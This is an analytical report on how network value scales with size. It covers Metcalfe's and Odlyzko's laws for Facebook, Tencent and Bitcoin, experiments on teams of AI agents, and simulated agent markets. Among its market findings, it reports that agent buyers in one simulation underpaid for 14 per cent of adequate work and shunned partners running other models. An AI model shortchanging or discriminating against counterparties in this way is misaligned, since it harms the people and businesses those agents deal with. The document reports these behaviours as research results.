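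Other financial measures give conflicting results. Facebook's revenue curves upwards as users increase, yet its enterprise value (roughly, the cost of buying the company and taking over its debts) forms a straight line when plotted against active users. But Scala and Delmastro found that the stock market value of most platforms settles at about ten times their advertising revenue, so value and revenue should curve in the same way. The result evidently depends on the measure and the years chosen.

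The best fit also depends on which revenue is counted. In 2019, advertising brought in only 18 per cent of Tencent's revenue, while financial technology and business services brought in 27 per cent. Advertising made up 98 per cent of Facebook's revenue the following year. When Zhang and Xu excluded revenue unrelated to social networking, the cube became the best fit for Tencent a year later than it had with total revenue, and the fourth power no longer fitted best in 2019.

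Service quality is harder to control for. Between 2004 and 2020, Facebook added video, better search for friends and an app that worked on any phone. Van Hove was right to control for such changes, and his measure, cost per user, had strengthened the case for the quadratic law in the earlier data. On the longer series, the same control reduced the errors of every law, but some coefficients in the linear, n log n and quadratic versions turned negative, which, taken literally, would mean that extra users or extra quality reduce revenue.

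The control may be flawed, because Zhang and Xu define cost as revenue minus net profit. Cost per user will therefore usually rise whenever revenue per user does, whether or not the service improves. Their cost figures also fit the cube of the number of users, with errors of 5.1 per cent for Facebook and 6.9 per cent for Tencent. If size alone were responsible, each new user would raise the cost of serving every other user, by a growing amount. It seems more likely that both companies hired more people and built more products as they earned more.

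Pooling different markets is also a problem because most people's friends live in their own country, so Meta's worldwide user count combines many networks that overlap only a little. New members in a poorer country add to the total but bring in little revenue, which is probably one reason Meta's exponent is 2.3 worldwide and 6.0 in the United States. Van Hove recommends scaling network size when the data cover several markets, for instance by using the share of each country's population that belongs to the network.

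A fit across different networks can also give the wrong growth rate for a single network, even when each network follows a simple law. *Local network growth* (2026) shows this for a related problem, the number of communities in a network. Across a mixed collection of networks, that number scales with network size to the power of about 0.8, but in the three systems where a single network could be followed over time, the exponent was 1. The 0.8 describes how the networks differ from one another, so it shouldn't be used to predict what happens as one of them grows.

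Some errors come from confusing a network's total value with its value to each member. Van Hove (2017), in *A note on "Cooperative interconnection settlement among ISPs through NAP"*, found this error in a model of internet providers deciding whether to link their networks. The model made each customer's benefit grow with the square of network size, but under Metcalfe's law only the total value grows that way, so the model exaggerated demand.

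Finally, the samples include only networks that succeeded. Facebook and Tencent are worth studying because both gained enormous numbers of users and enormous revenue. Networks that never attracted users, or never made money from them, don't have seventeen years of accounts to fit. MySpace is the obvious omission. Aral and colleagues cite evidence that Facebook overcame MySpace's large lead in users by recruiting groups of college friends, while MySpace's members had looser ties. If that is right, who joined mattered more than how many joined, and a sample that included MySpace would show a much weaker link between size and success.

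### Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies

Cryptocurrencies look like better test cases because their prices and transactions are public. Zhang and Xu cite two studies that claim the quadratic law fits, Alabi (2017) for several blockchain networks and Peterson (2018) for the price of Bitcoin over the medium to long term. *Exchange Rate Determination for Cryptocurrency Mergers* (2026) lists a later estimate for Bitcoin with an exponent of about 1.69, which means growth faster than n log n but slower than the quadratic law.

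The same work argues that a formula based on users alone is not a valuation, because it gives a positive value to any currency that has users, even if other things the currency needs are missing. *The Impact of Blockchain Governance on Network Scaling* (2026) objects that these fits ignore costs. If the cost of running and governing a blockchain grows faster than its value, the network may not be sustainable, even if its price tracks n² closely.

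The more basic problem is that Bitcoin's price may drive the number of users. People buy Bitcoin because its price has been going up, so this is at least as plausible as new users raising the price. Much of the price also reflects what buyers expect to sell for later. An exponent of 1.69 may therefore measure how strongly speculators respond to a boom.

### Data that could identify the exponent

To measure the exponent, a researcher needs the number of reachable members to change for a reason unrelated to the service's quality, its price or the demand for it. The researcher must also measure the network's value to its members before and after the change. Aral and colleagues' method would be suitable for measuring that value. Their own survey can't be used to estimate the exponent because each person imagined leaving while everyone else stayed, so it measured value at only one network size.

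Forced interconnection would be the cleanest test. Suppose a regulator orders a network of 1 million members to link up with one of 9 million. Everyone can now reach 10 million people, and nothing else about either service has changed. Under the quadratic law, the value to each member rises tenfold in the small network and by 11 per cent in the large one. Under n log n, it rises by about 17 per cent in the small network and by less than 1 per cent in the large one. Even a crude survey of the small network's members could distinguish a tenfold gain from a 17 per cent gain. Researchers could use a third network, unaffected by the order, to measure how values changed in general over the same months.

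Staggered entry, where a service opens in one region after another, could also work, because people in the first region gain new contacts each time another region joins. Facebook's early expansion from college to college had roughly this form. But the order must not depend on demand. If a company opens first where people are keenest, the value per newcomer will fall because of the schedule alone. A lottery, or a licensing timetable that the company doesn't control, would avoid this. At least three network sizes are needed to check whether the exponent stays constant as the network grows.

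Outages are more common and harder to interpret. When a failure cuts off a random half of a network's members, those still online lose half of their contacts. Member value then halves whatever the value of s, just as it doubles when a network that people join at random doubles in size. Such an outage therefore can't distinguish Metcalfe's law from Odlyzko's. It would have to cut off the people who joined last, because the two laws differ in how much value they assign to latecomers. A short outage also understates the loss, because people can wait until service returns.

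### What applies to AI agents

All of these statistical problems apply to agents, and some may be worse. The number of agents rises as models improve and prices fall, so a plot of agent revenue against agent numbers will slope upwards even if no agent contacts another.

Revenue can also understate growth in value. Suppose the number of agents in an ecosystem grows tenfold, each does as much work as before, and the price of a task falls by 80 per cent. Revenue only doubles, which gives an apparent elasticity of 0.3. An analyst relying on revenue would report that total value is levelling off, even though customers are getting ten times as much work done.

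The exponents shouldn't carry over to agent ecosystems funded by transaction fees or subscriptions. Scala and Delmastro attribute the steep curves to the sale of targeted advertising, which those ecosystems don't rely on. Revenue from fees on completed trades would track value somewhat better than advertising revenue does, as long as the operator keeps the fee rate constant.

These records also concern people who decided separately to join, so they aren't evidence about agent teams. An AI company can have many customers without having an ecosystem. If each customer uses their agents privately, the company is more like Netflix than Facebook, and its revenue could grow very fast without any network effect.

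Agents should be easier to experiment on than people. The operator of an agent directory could hide the newest half of the listings from a few randomly chosen members and compare what those members' agents earn or save with the results for everyone else. In a directory of 1,000, hiding those listings would reduce the network's value to a member by about half under the quadratic law and by about a tenth under n log n.

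## Experiments with teams of AI agents

The effect of a network's size is hard to isolate in company records because other things change as the network grows. Teams of AI agents are easier to study because a researcher can run the same task with 1, 5 and 30 agents and compare the results. These experiments show how a team's output grows when one owner controls all the agents, so agents with separate owners need to be studied separately.

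The first results seemed to favour large teams. *More Agents Is All You Need*, a 2024 paper, had copies of a model answer the same question and vote. It claimed that accuracy kept rising with the number of copies, as Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) recount in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Another group reported logistic growth, with performance rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off past 1,000 agents. Later experiments mostly found that the gains stop with far fewer agents.

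### Why thirty agents can count as two

A team's effective size, or how many independent agents it is worth, depends on how strongly its members' answers are correlated. If the answers of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, a team of N agents has an effective size of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Statisticians have long used this formula for surveys that interview several people from the same household or village. The average of N independent estimates has a variance of σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of one estimate. A positive correlation ρ between the estimates multiplies that variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, so the average is only as precise as an average of fewer independent estimates.

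When ρ is 0, every agent counts in full. When ρ is 0.5, 10 agents count as 1.8 and 100 agents as 1.98. A team can never count as more than 1/ρ agents, which is 2 in this case.

A team's effective size matters a lot when its agents vote. Suppose each agent has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. A majority vote is right about 86 per cent of the time with 29 independent agents, and 68 per cent of the time with five. If 29 agents have an effective size of five, their owner pays for all 29 but gets an accuracy of roughly 68 per cent.

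Bertalanič and Fortuna let the correlation depend on team size, as ρ = cN^−β. The constant c sets how strong the correlation is and β sets how fast it falls as the team grows. They named the result after Maximilien Ringelmann, who reported in 1913 that people pulling together each pull less hard as the group gets bigger. The formula has three regimes:

| β | Effective size of a large team | Elasticity of effective size |
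|---|---|---|
| 0 | levels off at 1/c (a hard ceiling) | falls towards 0 |
| between 0 and 1 | grows as N^β/c (sublinear) | approaches β |
| 1 or more | grows in proportion to N (linear) | approaches 1 |

No regime has an elasticity above 1 in a large team. This limit is built into the formula, because effective size cannot exceed actual size unless agents' answers are negatively correlated. The formula measures only redundancy, so it would miss any benefit from agents specialising in different parts of a job.

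### What happened when the agents debated

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested the formula in 44 settings with teams of up to 30 agents. Each setting combined a model, a task and a way of communicating. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The tasks were hard multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and GSM-Hard, a set of 1,017 word problems with numerical answers.

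Each agent first answered alone and then had two chances to revise. In the debate condition, it saw the previous answers of all the other agents. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In the placebo condition, it saw answers to unrelated questions.

Debate produced a hard ceiling on all three tasks. However many agents took part, they supplied the equivalent of about 1.2 independent answers on the two multiple-choice sets and 1.8 on the word problems. Without peer influence, the word problems moved into the sublinear regime, with c around 0.33 and β around 0.25. The correlation is then 0.14 in a team of 30, and the effective size is

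30 / (1 + 29 × 0.14) ≈ 5.9

At 300 agents, the correlation falls to 0.08 and the effective size is about 12, so ten times as many agents supply only about twice as much information. The figure for 300 is an extrapolation, but the formula has predicted results for smaller teams fairly well. When Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted it to teams of two, three and five, it predicted the results for teams of 7 to 30 with an average error of 5.5 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for an ordinary power law and 73 per cent for a logistic curve.

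They also offer an explanation for the ceiling. Suppose that an agent with a minority answer has a fixed chance α of switching for each peer it sees with the most common answer. If it sees k peers in each of τ rounds, and the correlation before any discussion is ρ₀, the correlation afterwards is about

ρ = 1 − (1 − ρ₀)(1 − α)^(kτ)

The formula doesn't include team size, so the correlation stays the same in larger teams as long as ρ₀ and α do. This is the condition for a hard ceiling. For example, if ρ₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.1, three rounds with four peers raise the correlation to 0.86 and lower the ceiling from 2 to about 1.2. The formula also predicts that seeing two peers for six rounds has the same effect as seeing four peers for three. In teams of ten working on the word problems, such combinations gave similar correlations, from 0.66 to 0.69.

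Redundancy also came from using copies of the same model. On the MMLU questions, the correlation was already about 0.97 before the agents had seen one another's answers.

A low effective team size is also not necessarily a bad sign, because agents that are always right always agree and so have an effective size of 1. This probably explains part of the result for Qwen3-8B, which spends longer reasoning before it answers. It got 87 per cent of the MMLU questions right alone, and five debating copies had an effective size of 1.02. On the word problems, a high effective size can reflect varied errors, and much of the variety behind the figure of 5.9 consists of different wrong numbers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether answers were right or wrong, they found a hard ceiling in every condition, including those without peers.

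In this experiment, the accuracy results showed no measurable benefit from links between identical agents. On the word problems, accuracy rose from 10 per cent for a single agent to between 26 and 28 per cent for a team, but self-correction raised it by 18.2 percentage points and debate by only 16.4. The placebo had the same effect on effective size as self-correction, which suggests that the agents benefited from a second look and gained nothing from what their peers had written. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per effective agent.

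### Mixing different models

Agents built on different models should make different mistakes. When Bertalanič and Fortuna mixed three small models from different developers, the ceilings rose by 45 to 65 per cent, from 1.2–1.8 independent answers to 1.8–2.9. β stayed close to zero on all three tasks, so the ceilings remained, although the researchers describe the result as escaping the hard-ceiling regime.

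A larger model had the opposite effect. With Qwen2.5-32B, which has more than four times as many parameters, the debate ceilings were only 1.0 to 1.3. If this continues as models improve, teams of identical agents will become more redundant, at least on questions that a single agent can already answer well.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, give a theoretical reason to expect a ceiling on the gains from adding agents. A team can't gain more information about an answer than its initial uncertainty, which is two bits for a question with four equally likely options. They assume that each independent line of reasoning uncovers any missing piece of evidence with probability α, so that after K lines at most (1 − α)^K of the uncertainty remains. If α is 0.4, at most 36 per cent remains after two lines and 8 per cent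 after five, so even a perfectly diverse team soon has little left to find out about a single question.

Their experiments used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven sets of questions, with teams of 2 to 16. They made the agents different by giving them different underlying models, different personas (such as "a careful logician"), or both. The number of agents needed to match 16 identical ones was:

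| What differs between agents | Agents needed when voting | Agents needed when debating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| Persona | 8 | 12 |
| Model | 4 | 4 |
| Model and persona | 2 | 2 |

The comparison in the last row favours the mixed teams. The score for 16 identical agents is an average over the three models, including the weakest, so some of the gain may come from having the best model on every mixed team. Sixteen copies of the best model would be a harder test. Sixteen identical agents are also a weak baseline, since Yang and colleagues found that teams of identical agents stop improving at around four agents, while diverse teams kept improving up to about eight.

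Diversity can also fail to help. On a set of school science questions, giving debating agents different personas made their reasoning more varied, but accuracy fell from 81.6 to 81.0 per cent. Yang and colleagues found that the best teams reached their correct answers through more varied reasoning than their wrong ones. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) found that models which do well alone can fail in certain pairings when they have to work together, a problem that voting avoids.

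### Work that requires tools

Answering exam questions is a poor test of teamwork because there is nothing to divide up. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues used six tests in which agents have to search, run programs or handle files. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

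Kim and colleagues matched the computing budgets, so each agent in a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. This makes the comparison fair in one sense, because a team can't win simply by spending more. The results varied enormously:

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative to single agent | Worst team, relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information on websites | 32% | +9% | −35% |
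| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |

Results ranged from +80.8 to −70.0 per cent and averaged −0.3 per cent over all teams. The difference is fairly easy to understand from the records of individual runs. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and craft the item in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the agent doing the crafting had immediate access to both.

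Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. In their regression, the effect of a larger team is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's score in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45 per cent.

The idea is plausible, since a strong agent leaves less for others to add, but the 45 per cent threshold is uncertain. The estimate of 0.040 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be quite far from 45 per cent. The −0.236 term also stops being statistically significant after allowing for all 260 results coming from only six tests. The threshold did give the right prediction in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on the software and command-line tests. But as the table shows,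 a single-agent score below the threshold did not guarantee that a team would do better, and some teams did better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent scored 63 per cent.

### The price of coordination

The four kinds of team differed in who could talk to whom. Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their outputs. Centralised teams had one agent that assigned and checked the work. In decentralised teams, all the agents debated with one another, and hybrid teams combined a central agent with some direct contact between the others.

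| Arrangement | Average turns per task | Extra turns | Error amplification | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | none | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 | 45.2% |

Kim and colleagues estimated the error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents from the extra work that coordination failures cause during a run, so it does not mean that these agents failed 17 times as often. The share of failed tasks rose only from 53.4 to 63.0 per cent, a factor of about 1.2. The ranking still makes sense, because nobody checks the work of independent agents before the program combines it. More communication also brought its own errors. Misread messages and conflicting assignments affected 12.4 per cent of hybrid runs but only 1.8 per cent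 of centralised ones.

The number of turns T rose steeply with the number of agents n:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 36 turns for four agents and 157 for ten, which is 22 times as many as a single agent needs. Runs averaged 4,800 tokens. If that budget is fixed, a single agent can spend about 670 tokens on each turn, but a team of ten only about 30. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams hit a hard limit beyond three or four agents. But they fitted the curve to the averages for each arrangement, and teams of three differed widely, from 11 turns for independent agents to 26 for decentralised ones. The limit also depends on the budget, and an owner who gives each new agent its own budget would not face it in the same form.

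The study's full statistical model explains only a modest part of the variation in success, with a cross-validated R² of 0.373 (1 would be a perfect prediction). A simpler version that uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination together add very little. The full model is more useful for choosing between arrangements of agents, and it correctly predicted the best one in 87 per cent of cases not used to fit it. The study found that the number of agents had no significant effect on success on average.

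The same study casts some doubt on mixing models. Across 13 mixed teams on the web-browsing test, the centralised ones scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. The decentralised ones scored 2.0 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, who mixed models of roughly equal ability, but they suggest that replacing a strong agent with a weaker one for the sake of diversity usually isn't worthwhile.

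### Is there a best team size?

Several studies report that performance rises with team size, peaks and then falls. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of one to eight agents. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, and then the first agent gave the final answer. With small models, performance tended to fall with each added agent. With models of about 70 billion parameters, it often peaked between one and eight agents. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8 per cent with two agents, 72.6 per cent with four and 64.7 per cent with eight.

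Those scores rest on only 17 questions per subject, which Li and colleagues ran three times for a total of 51 answers. Four agents got 37 right and eight got 33. A similar pattern appears in other subjects and in a second system where agents debate more freely, so it is probably real, but there are too few answers to show exactly where scores peak. In philosophy, however, one model got worse as the team grew and then partly recovered at eight agents.

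Li and colleagues attribute the decline to coordination, particularly the way a line of reasoning breaks up when it passes from agent to agent. Longer conversations could also have caused the decline, because models can lose track of long texts, but the peak remained when the researchers padded every conversation to the same length with neutral filler.

Their teams were also expensive, because each agent read all the earlier messages before each turn. Four agents speaking for three rounds write 12 messages and read 66, counting every time a message is read. Eight agents write 24 and read 276, about four times as many.

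Metcalfe's law uses the same count of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, to describe a network's value, but here it describes the work of communicating. Each pair adds a message that an agent has to read, and reading it may bring no benefit. None of the experiments so far has shown a team's output growing with the square of its size.

An owner can avoid most of the quadratic growth in links by restricting which agents talk to each other. If all messages go through one coordinating agent, a team of eight needs 7 links instead of 28, and a team of 1,000 needs 999 instead of 499,500. In the study that reported logistic growth, agents passed information only to their neighbours. Li and colleagues credit this with keeping conversations short enough for teams of hundreds or thousands of agents.

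In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026), Wu, Liang and Hu had teams of 1 to 32 agents, all using the same model, build eight kinds of web application, such as an online shop and a library catalogue. The number of tokens per agent was lowest in teams of around eight. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

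Total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so this result does not show the best size for a software team. Tokens per agent fall whenever the total grows more slowly than the number of agents, which could mean that the later agents had less to do. A single agent cost the least in this experiment. A team of eight might be worth the extra cost to the owner if it produced better software or finished sooner, but Wu and colleagues did not compare quality across team sizes.

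They did compare quality for a separate design, in which a coordinator directs specialised agents. It completed 85.7 per cent of the required functions, against 82.0 per cent for the coding tool Claude Code. It used about the same number of tokens but took a third longer. This comparison does not show how value grows with the number of agents.

### What AI companies report about much larger teams

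Most of these experiments used small models or models that newer ones have since surpassed. The strongest models in Kim and colleagues' study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks were also short, whereas AI companies have run far larger teams on work that takes hours or days.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system. By November, Anthropic was running a thousand agents together. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that this team wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier team of dozens of agents had needed 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. The new team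 used a third as many tokens, and its proof was one-seventh as long.

These numbers don't show how much the extra agents contributed, because the thousand agents also ran on a newer model and started with 47 proved lemmas from the earlier project and a list of 60 statements to prove. If the first team had 50 agents, the number of agents rose by a factor of 20 and the speed by a factor of 9. An unknown part of the speedup came from the better model and the head start.

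Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a limit of three or four agents. One reason for the difference is that the thousand agents wrote an average of about 2 million tokens each, more than 400 times the token budget of an entire team in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Another is that the agents weren't all answering the same question. Redundancy is harmful when 30 identical agents vote on one answer, but those agents can still prove 30 different lemmas. Bertalanič and Fortuna's measure of effective team size doesn't apply to that kind of work. A proof also suits large teams unusually well, because a computer can check each piece and reject the incorrect ones before other agents build on them.

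Amdahl's law limits how much a team can speed up a job by dividing the work. If 5 per cent of the job has to happen in sequence, no team can finish it more than 20 times as fast as one agent. Fifty agents can work 14.5 times as fast, and a thousand can work 19.6 times as fast. The value to the owner therefore levels off even if coordination takes no effort and every agent is useful. This limit doesn't apply to unrelated tasks, such as processing a thousand separate invoices. A thousand agents can do a thousand times as much of that work as one agent, but this growth is linear and doesn't require the agents to be connected.

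Coordinating many agents is difficult in practice. Martin reports that more than half of the runs with 100 agents on one shared machine had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Anthropic then gave each agent its own virtual machine and connected them through a shared database, where they claimed tasks and left notes. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers. In the earlier project, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what others had done.

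The clearest evidence that organisation matters comes from the coding company Cursor. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compared an old and a new system for running large teams. Both had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation, with the same models and time limit. With the model Grok 4.5, the new system passed 80 per cent of a hidden set of tests in four hours, while Cursor had to pause the old one within two hours. In the new system, planner agents divide up the goal and worker agents carry out the pieces, so no worker has to keep track of the whole project. Lin suspects that this focus helps more than working in parallel does. If so, part of a team's benefit comes from dividing up what one agent would otherwise have to attend to, and that part might appear with only a few agents.

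Ordinary coding tools now start extra agents by themselves. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found that they created an average of 6.7 helper agents on easy tasks and 15.8 on hard ones, although OpenAI's Codex started far fewer. The number of agents a tool starts is not necessarily the number that works best. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) measured a 1.56-fold gain in efficiency from a parallel coding system that cost 60 per cent more, so efficiency rose almost in proportion to cost. On two sets of programming projects, Claude Code's agent teams were the fastest option, but their code was worse than that of agents working in sequence.

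Splitting jobs selectively seems to help. *SquidAgent* (2026) describes a system that splits a job only when it expects to save more time than coordination takes. The system produced 2.2 times as many words per second as Claude Code over nine tasks, with the largest gains on big jobs with many independent parts. Words per second is a crude measure of useful work, but the pattern fits what Kim and colleagues found with much weaker models.

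Large teams also depend on a clear chain of command. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, sending a request and getting back a result, but still struggle when they have to deal with one another as equals with their own goals. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone. An owner can solve much of this problem by putting one agent in charge, as Anthropic did in the Fermat project, but agents with different owners have no common boss.

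The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that large numbers of agents will make AI dramatically more capable (Naam 2026, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*). The Fermat run doesn't refute him, because a smaller team had already proved the same theorem. But it does show that a very large team can finish a long project quickly, which may be worth a great deal to its owner even if a small team would eventually finish it too.

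The laboratory reports therefore extend the range of team sizes known to be useful from a handful of agents to at least a thousand, for work that divides well and is easy to check. They don't show how output grows with team size. Measuring that would take runs of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents with the same model, starting material and budget per agent, and no laboratory seems to have published such a series. The experiment would be fairly cheap by the laboratories' standards. The thousand-agent proof took just over a day, and a ten-agent run could stop after the same number of hours, so that the two could be compared by the number of statements proved.

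## Simulated markets and open populations of agents

Unlike the members of an agent team, agents with different owners may overcharge, underpay or ignore one another. Researchers have simulated markets of such agents and measured activity on Moltbook, the social network for agents. Most of these studies kept the number of agents fixed or let it change along with other factors, so they can't show how value grows with the number of agents. Two of them varied how many sellers a buyer could choose from, and neither found that buyers gained much from the extra choice.

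### When buyers can reach more sellers

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft had assistant agents order restaurant meals or hire contractors for simulated customers. They ran a market with 33 customers and 99 businesses, and a larger one with 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each assistant agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received priced proposals and paid for one. An order was worth twice the average price of the requested items if it met every requirement, such as outdoor seating, and nothing otherwise. If a suitable meal was worth $20 and cost $9, the customer gained $11, whereas a wrong order at the same price lost the customer $9.

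The best models came close to the highest possible welfare when a perfect search tool gave them the three best matches. Bansal and colleagues then switched to an ordinary search tool and raised the number of results from 3 to 100. In the larger restaurant market, customers ended up worse off:

| Model | Change in customers' total gain | Implied elasticity of member value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.3% | −0.01 |
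| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | −44% | −0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −65.4% | −0.30 |

Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them, but this didn't improve its results. Agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. Bansal and colleagues suspect that these habits reinforce each other, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a bad offer first.

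This is weaker evidence about market size than it looks. The researchers created about three businesses for each customer, based on what that customer wanted, and made sure that no customer's order was contained in another's. Most of the other 297 businesses therefore had nothing useful to offer, so longer lists could cause mistakes but add little value. The experiment is a good test of whether agents can ignore irrelevant sellers, but it doesn't show what happens when the extra sellers are worth dealing with. The models tested, all more than a year old, often failed to ignore the irrelevant ones.

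*LLM eBay* (2026), by Shen, Yang and colleagues, simulates a market for language models already trained to write in a particular style. A buyer who starts from a similar model needs less computing to train their own, so extra sellers were at least potentially useful. Increasing the number of sellers from 25 to 200 raised buyers' savings only from 71.4 to 73.7 per cent of the full training cost. Eight times as many sellers thus made each buyer about 3 per cent better off, an elasticity of member value of 0.015.

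Buyers' value levelled off partly because of how the simulation was set up. Shen and colleagues drew the writing styles from five clusters, so a market of 25 sellers already had an average of five per cluster. Savings also can't exceed 100 per cent, which rules out quadratic growth. The buyers and sellers followed formulas, so the simulation leaves out the search mistakes seen in *Magentic Marketplace*. Sellers may have done worse than buyers. If the number of buyers stayed at the default of 500, average sales per seller could not exceed 20 in the smallest market and 2.5 in the largest.

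Searching more widely may not help if an agent misjudges what its owner wants. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones" look for partners on people's behalf. When people differ in enough ways, even small errors in the clones make searching an infinite population worse than meeting two people in person. The model is about matching people, but a shopping agent that misjudges its owner's tastes would have a similar problem.

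### Markets of a fixed size

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) found that trade between agents can create value. Its market had 25 agents, which combined five models with five skills, such as coding and data analysis. Each agent received tasks that it could not do itself and hired another agent through sealed bids. It had to pay half the agreed price and decided whether to pay the rest after seeing the work. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest.

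The measure of value was surplus, the value of the work minus the cost of computing. Surplus per completed task was 58 per cent higher than when agents did their own tasks. But this comparison doesn't show how value grows with the number of agents. The whole gain could come from having five skills available, in which case five well-chosen agents might do as well as 25. The figure also leaves out tasks that nobody completed, so the gain per agent may differ from 58 per cent.

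When agents dealt with strangers, the computing cost of bidding, choosing and checking made single-task contracts unprofitable, so each contract covered ten similar pieces of work. Even then, buyers underpaid for 14 per cent of adequate work. When Liu and colleagues let agents see which model their partners ran on, trade between agents on different models fell sharply, and neither quality nor wealth improved. If agents had traded only with others on the same model, each would have had 4 possible partners instead of 24. The number of members is therefore a poor measure of a market's size when members refuse to deal with one another.

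*Economy of Minds* (2026), by Qi, Su and colleagues at Harvard and MIT, instead uses market prices to organise weak agents that together solve one task. At each step, every agent checks whether it can contribute, and the highest bidder among those that can gets to act. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the last agent to act collects the reward for the finished task.

Suppose three agents act in turn, with bids of 2, 3 and 4, and the final reward is 10. The first agent pays 2 and receives 3 from the second, a profit of 1. The second pays 3 and receives 4, also a profit of 1. The third pays 4 and collects 10, a profit of 6. Agents that set up useful work for others therefore earn money without receiving the final reward. All agents also pay rent from time to time. Those that run out of money disappear, and variations on rich or failed agents replace them.

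On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 15.9 per cent to a best result of 57.0 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent for a single agent using the same model without restrictions. The mean for the same set-up was 43.9 per cent, below the single agent's score. This mean may understate what the trained population could do if it includes results from early in training, as the mean in the project's scientific research test does.

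The auctions seem to have mattered less than the turnover of agents. In a test on financial research, removing the auctions lowered mean accuracy from 52.5 to 48.0 per cent, a difference of less than one question on a 20-question test. Without replacements for failed agents, accuracy fell to 26.0 per cent. Qi and colleagues also added a generalist with access to all the tools, to see if it would take over. It multiplied briefly and then dwindled to one copy, while some groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents. This is slight evidence against a single winner, but all the agents ran on the same model, and a generalist with a much better model might have done better.

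*Economy of Minds* is closer to an agent team than to an ecosystem, because the agents' money is used only to decide which of them acts, and they all serve the researchers' goal. John reports in *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (2026) that the populations had only 10 to 17 agents. The researchers did not vary population size to test its effect. They plan to compare these populations with a single stronger model on an equal computing budget, but have not yet done so.

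Several other simulated markets are evidence about agents' behaviour but not about growth. In *Market-Bench* (2026), a few of 20 competing agents steadily multiplied their capital while most struggled to break even. The study tested only one market configuration, so it doesn't show that capital concentrates more in larger markets. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) used double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices. Markets of agents approached the equilibrium price more slowly than human markets or not at all, and so allocated goods less efficiently. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that formal matching rules worked better than free negotiation, and lists the limited size of its market as a weakness. An ecosystem's growth may therefore depend on its trading rules and its agents' skill as well as on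 the number of members.

Other models assume a network effect from the start. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) gave 50 agents a price, a private value for taking part and a network effect whose strength the researchers chose. The agents' choices departed from textbook predictions, and more so when the network effect was stronger. The results are useful for judging whether agents can anticipate what others will do, but not for measuring how value grows with the number of agents, because the researchers decided that in advance.

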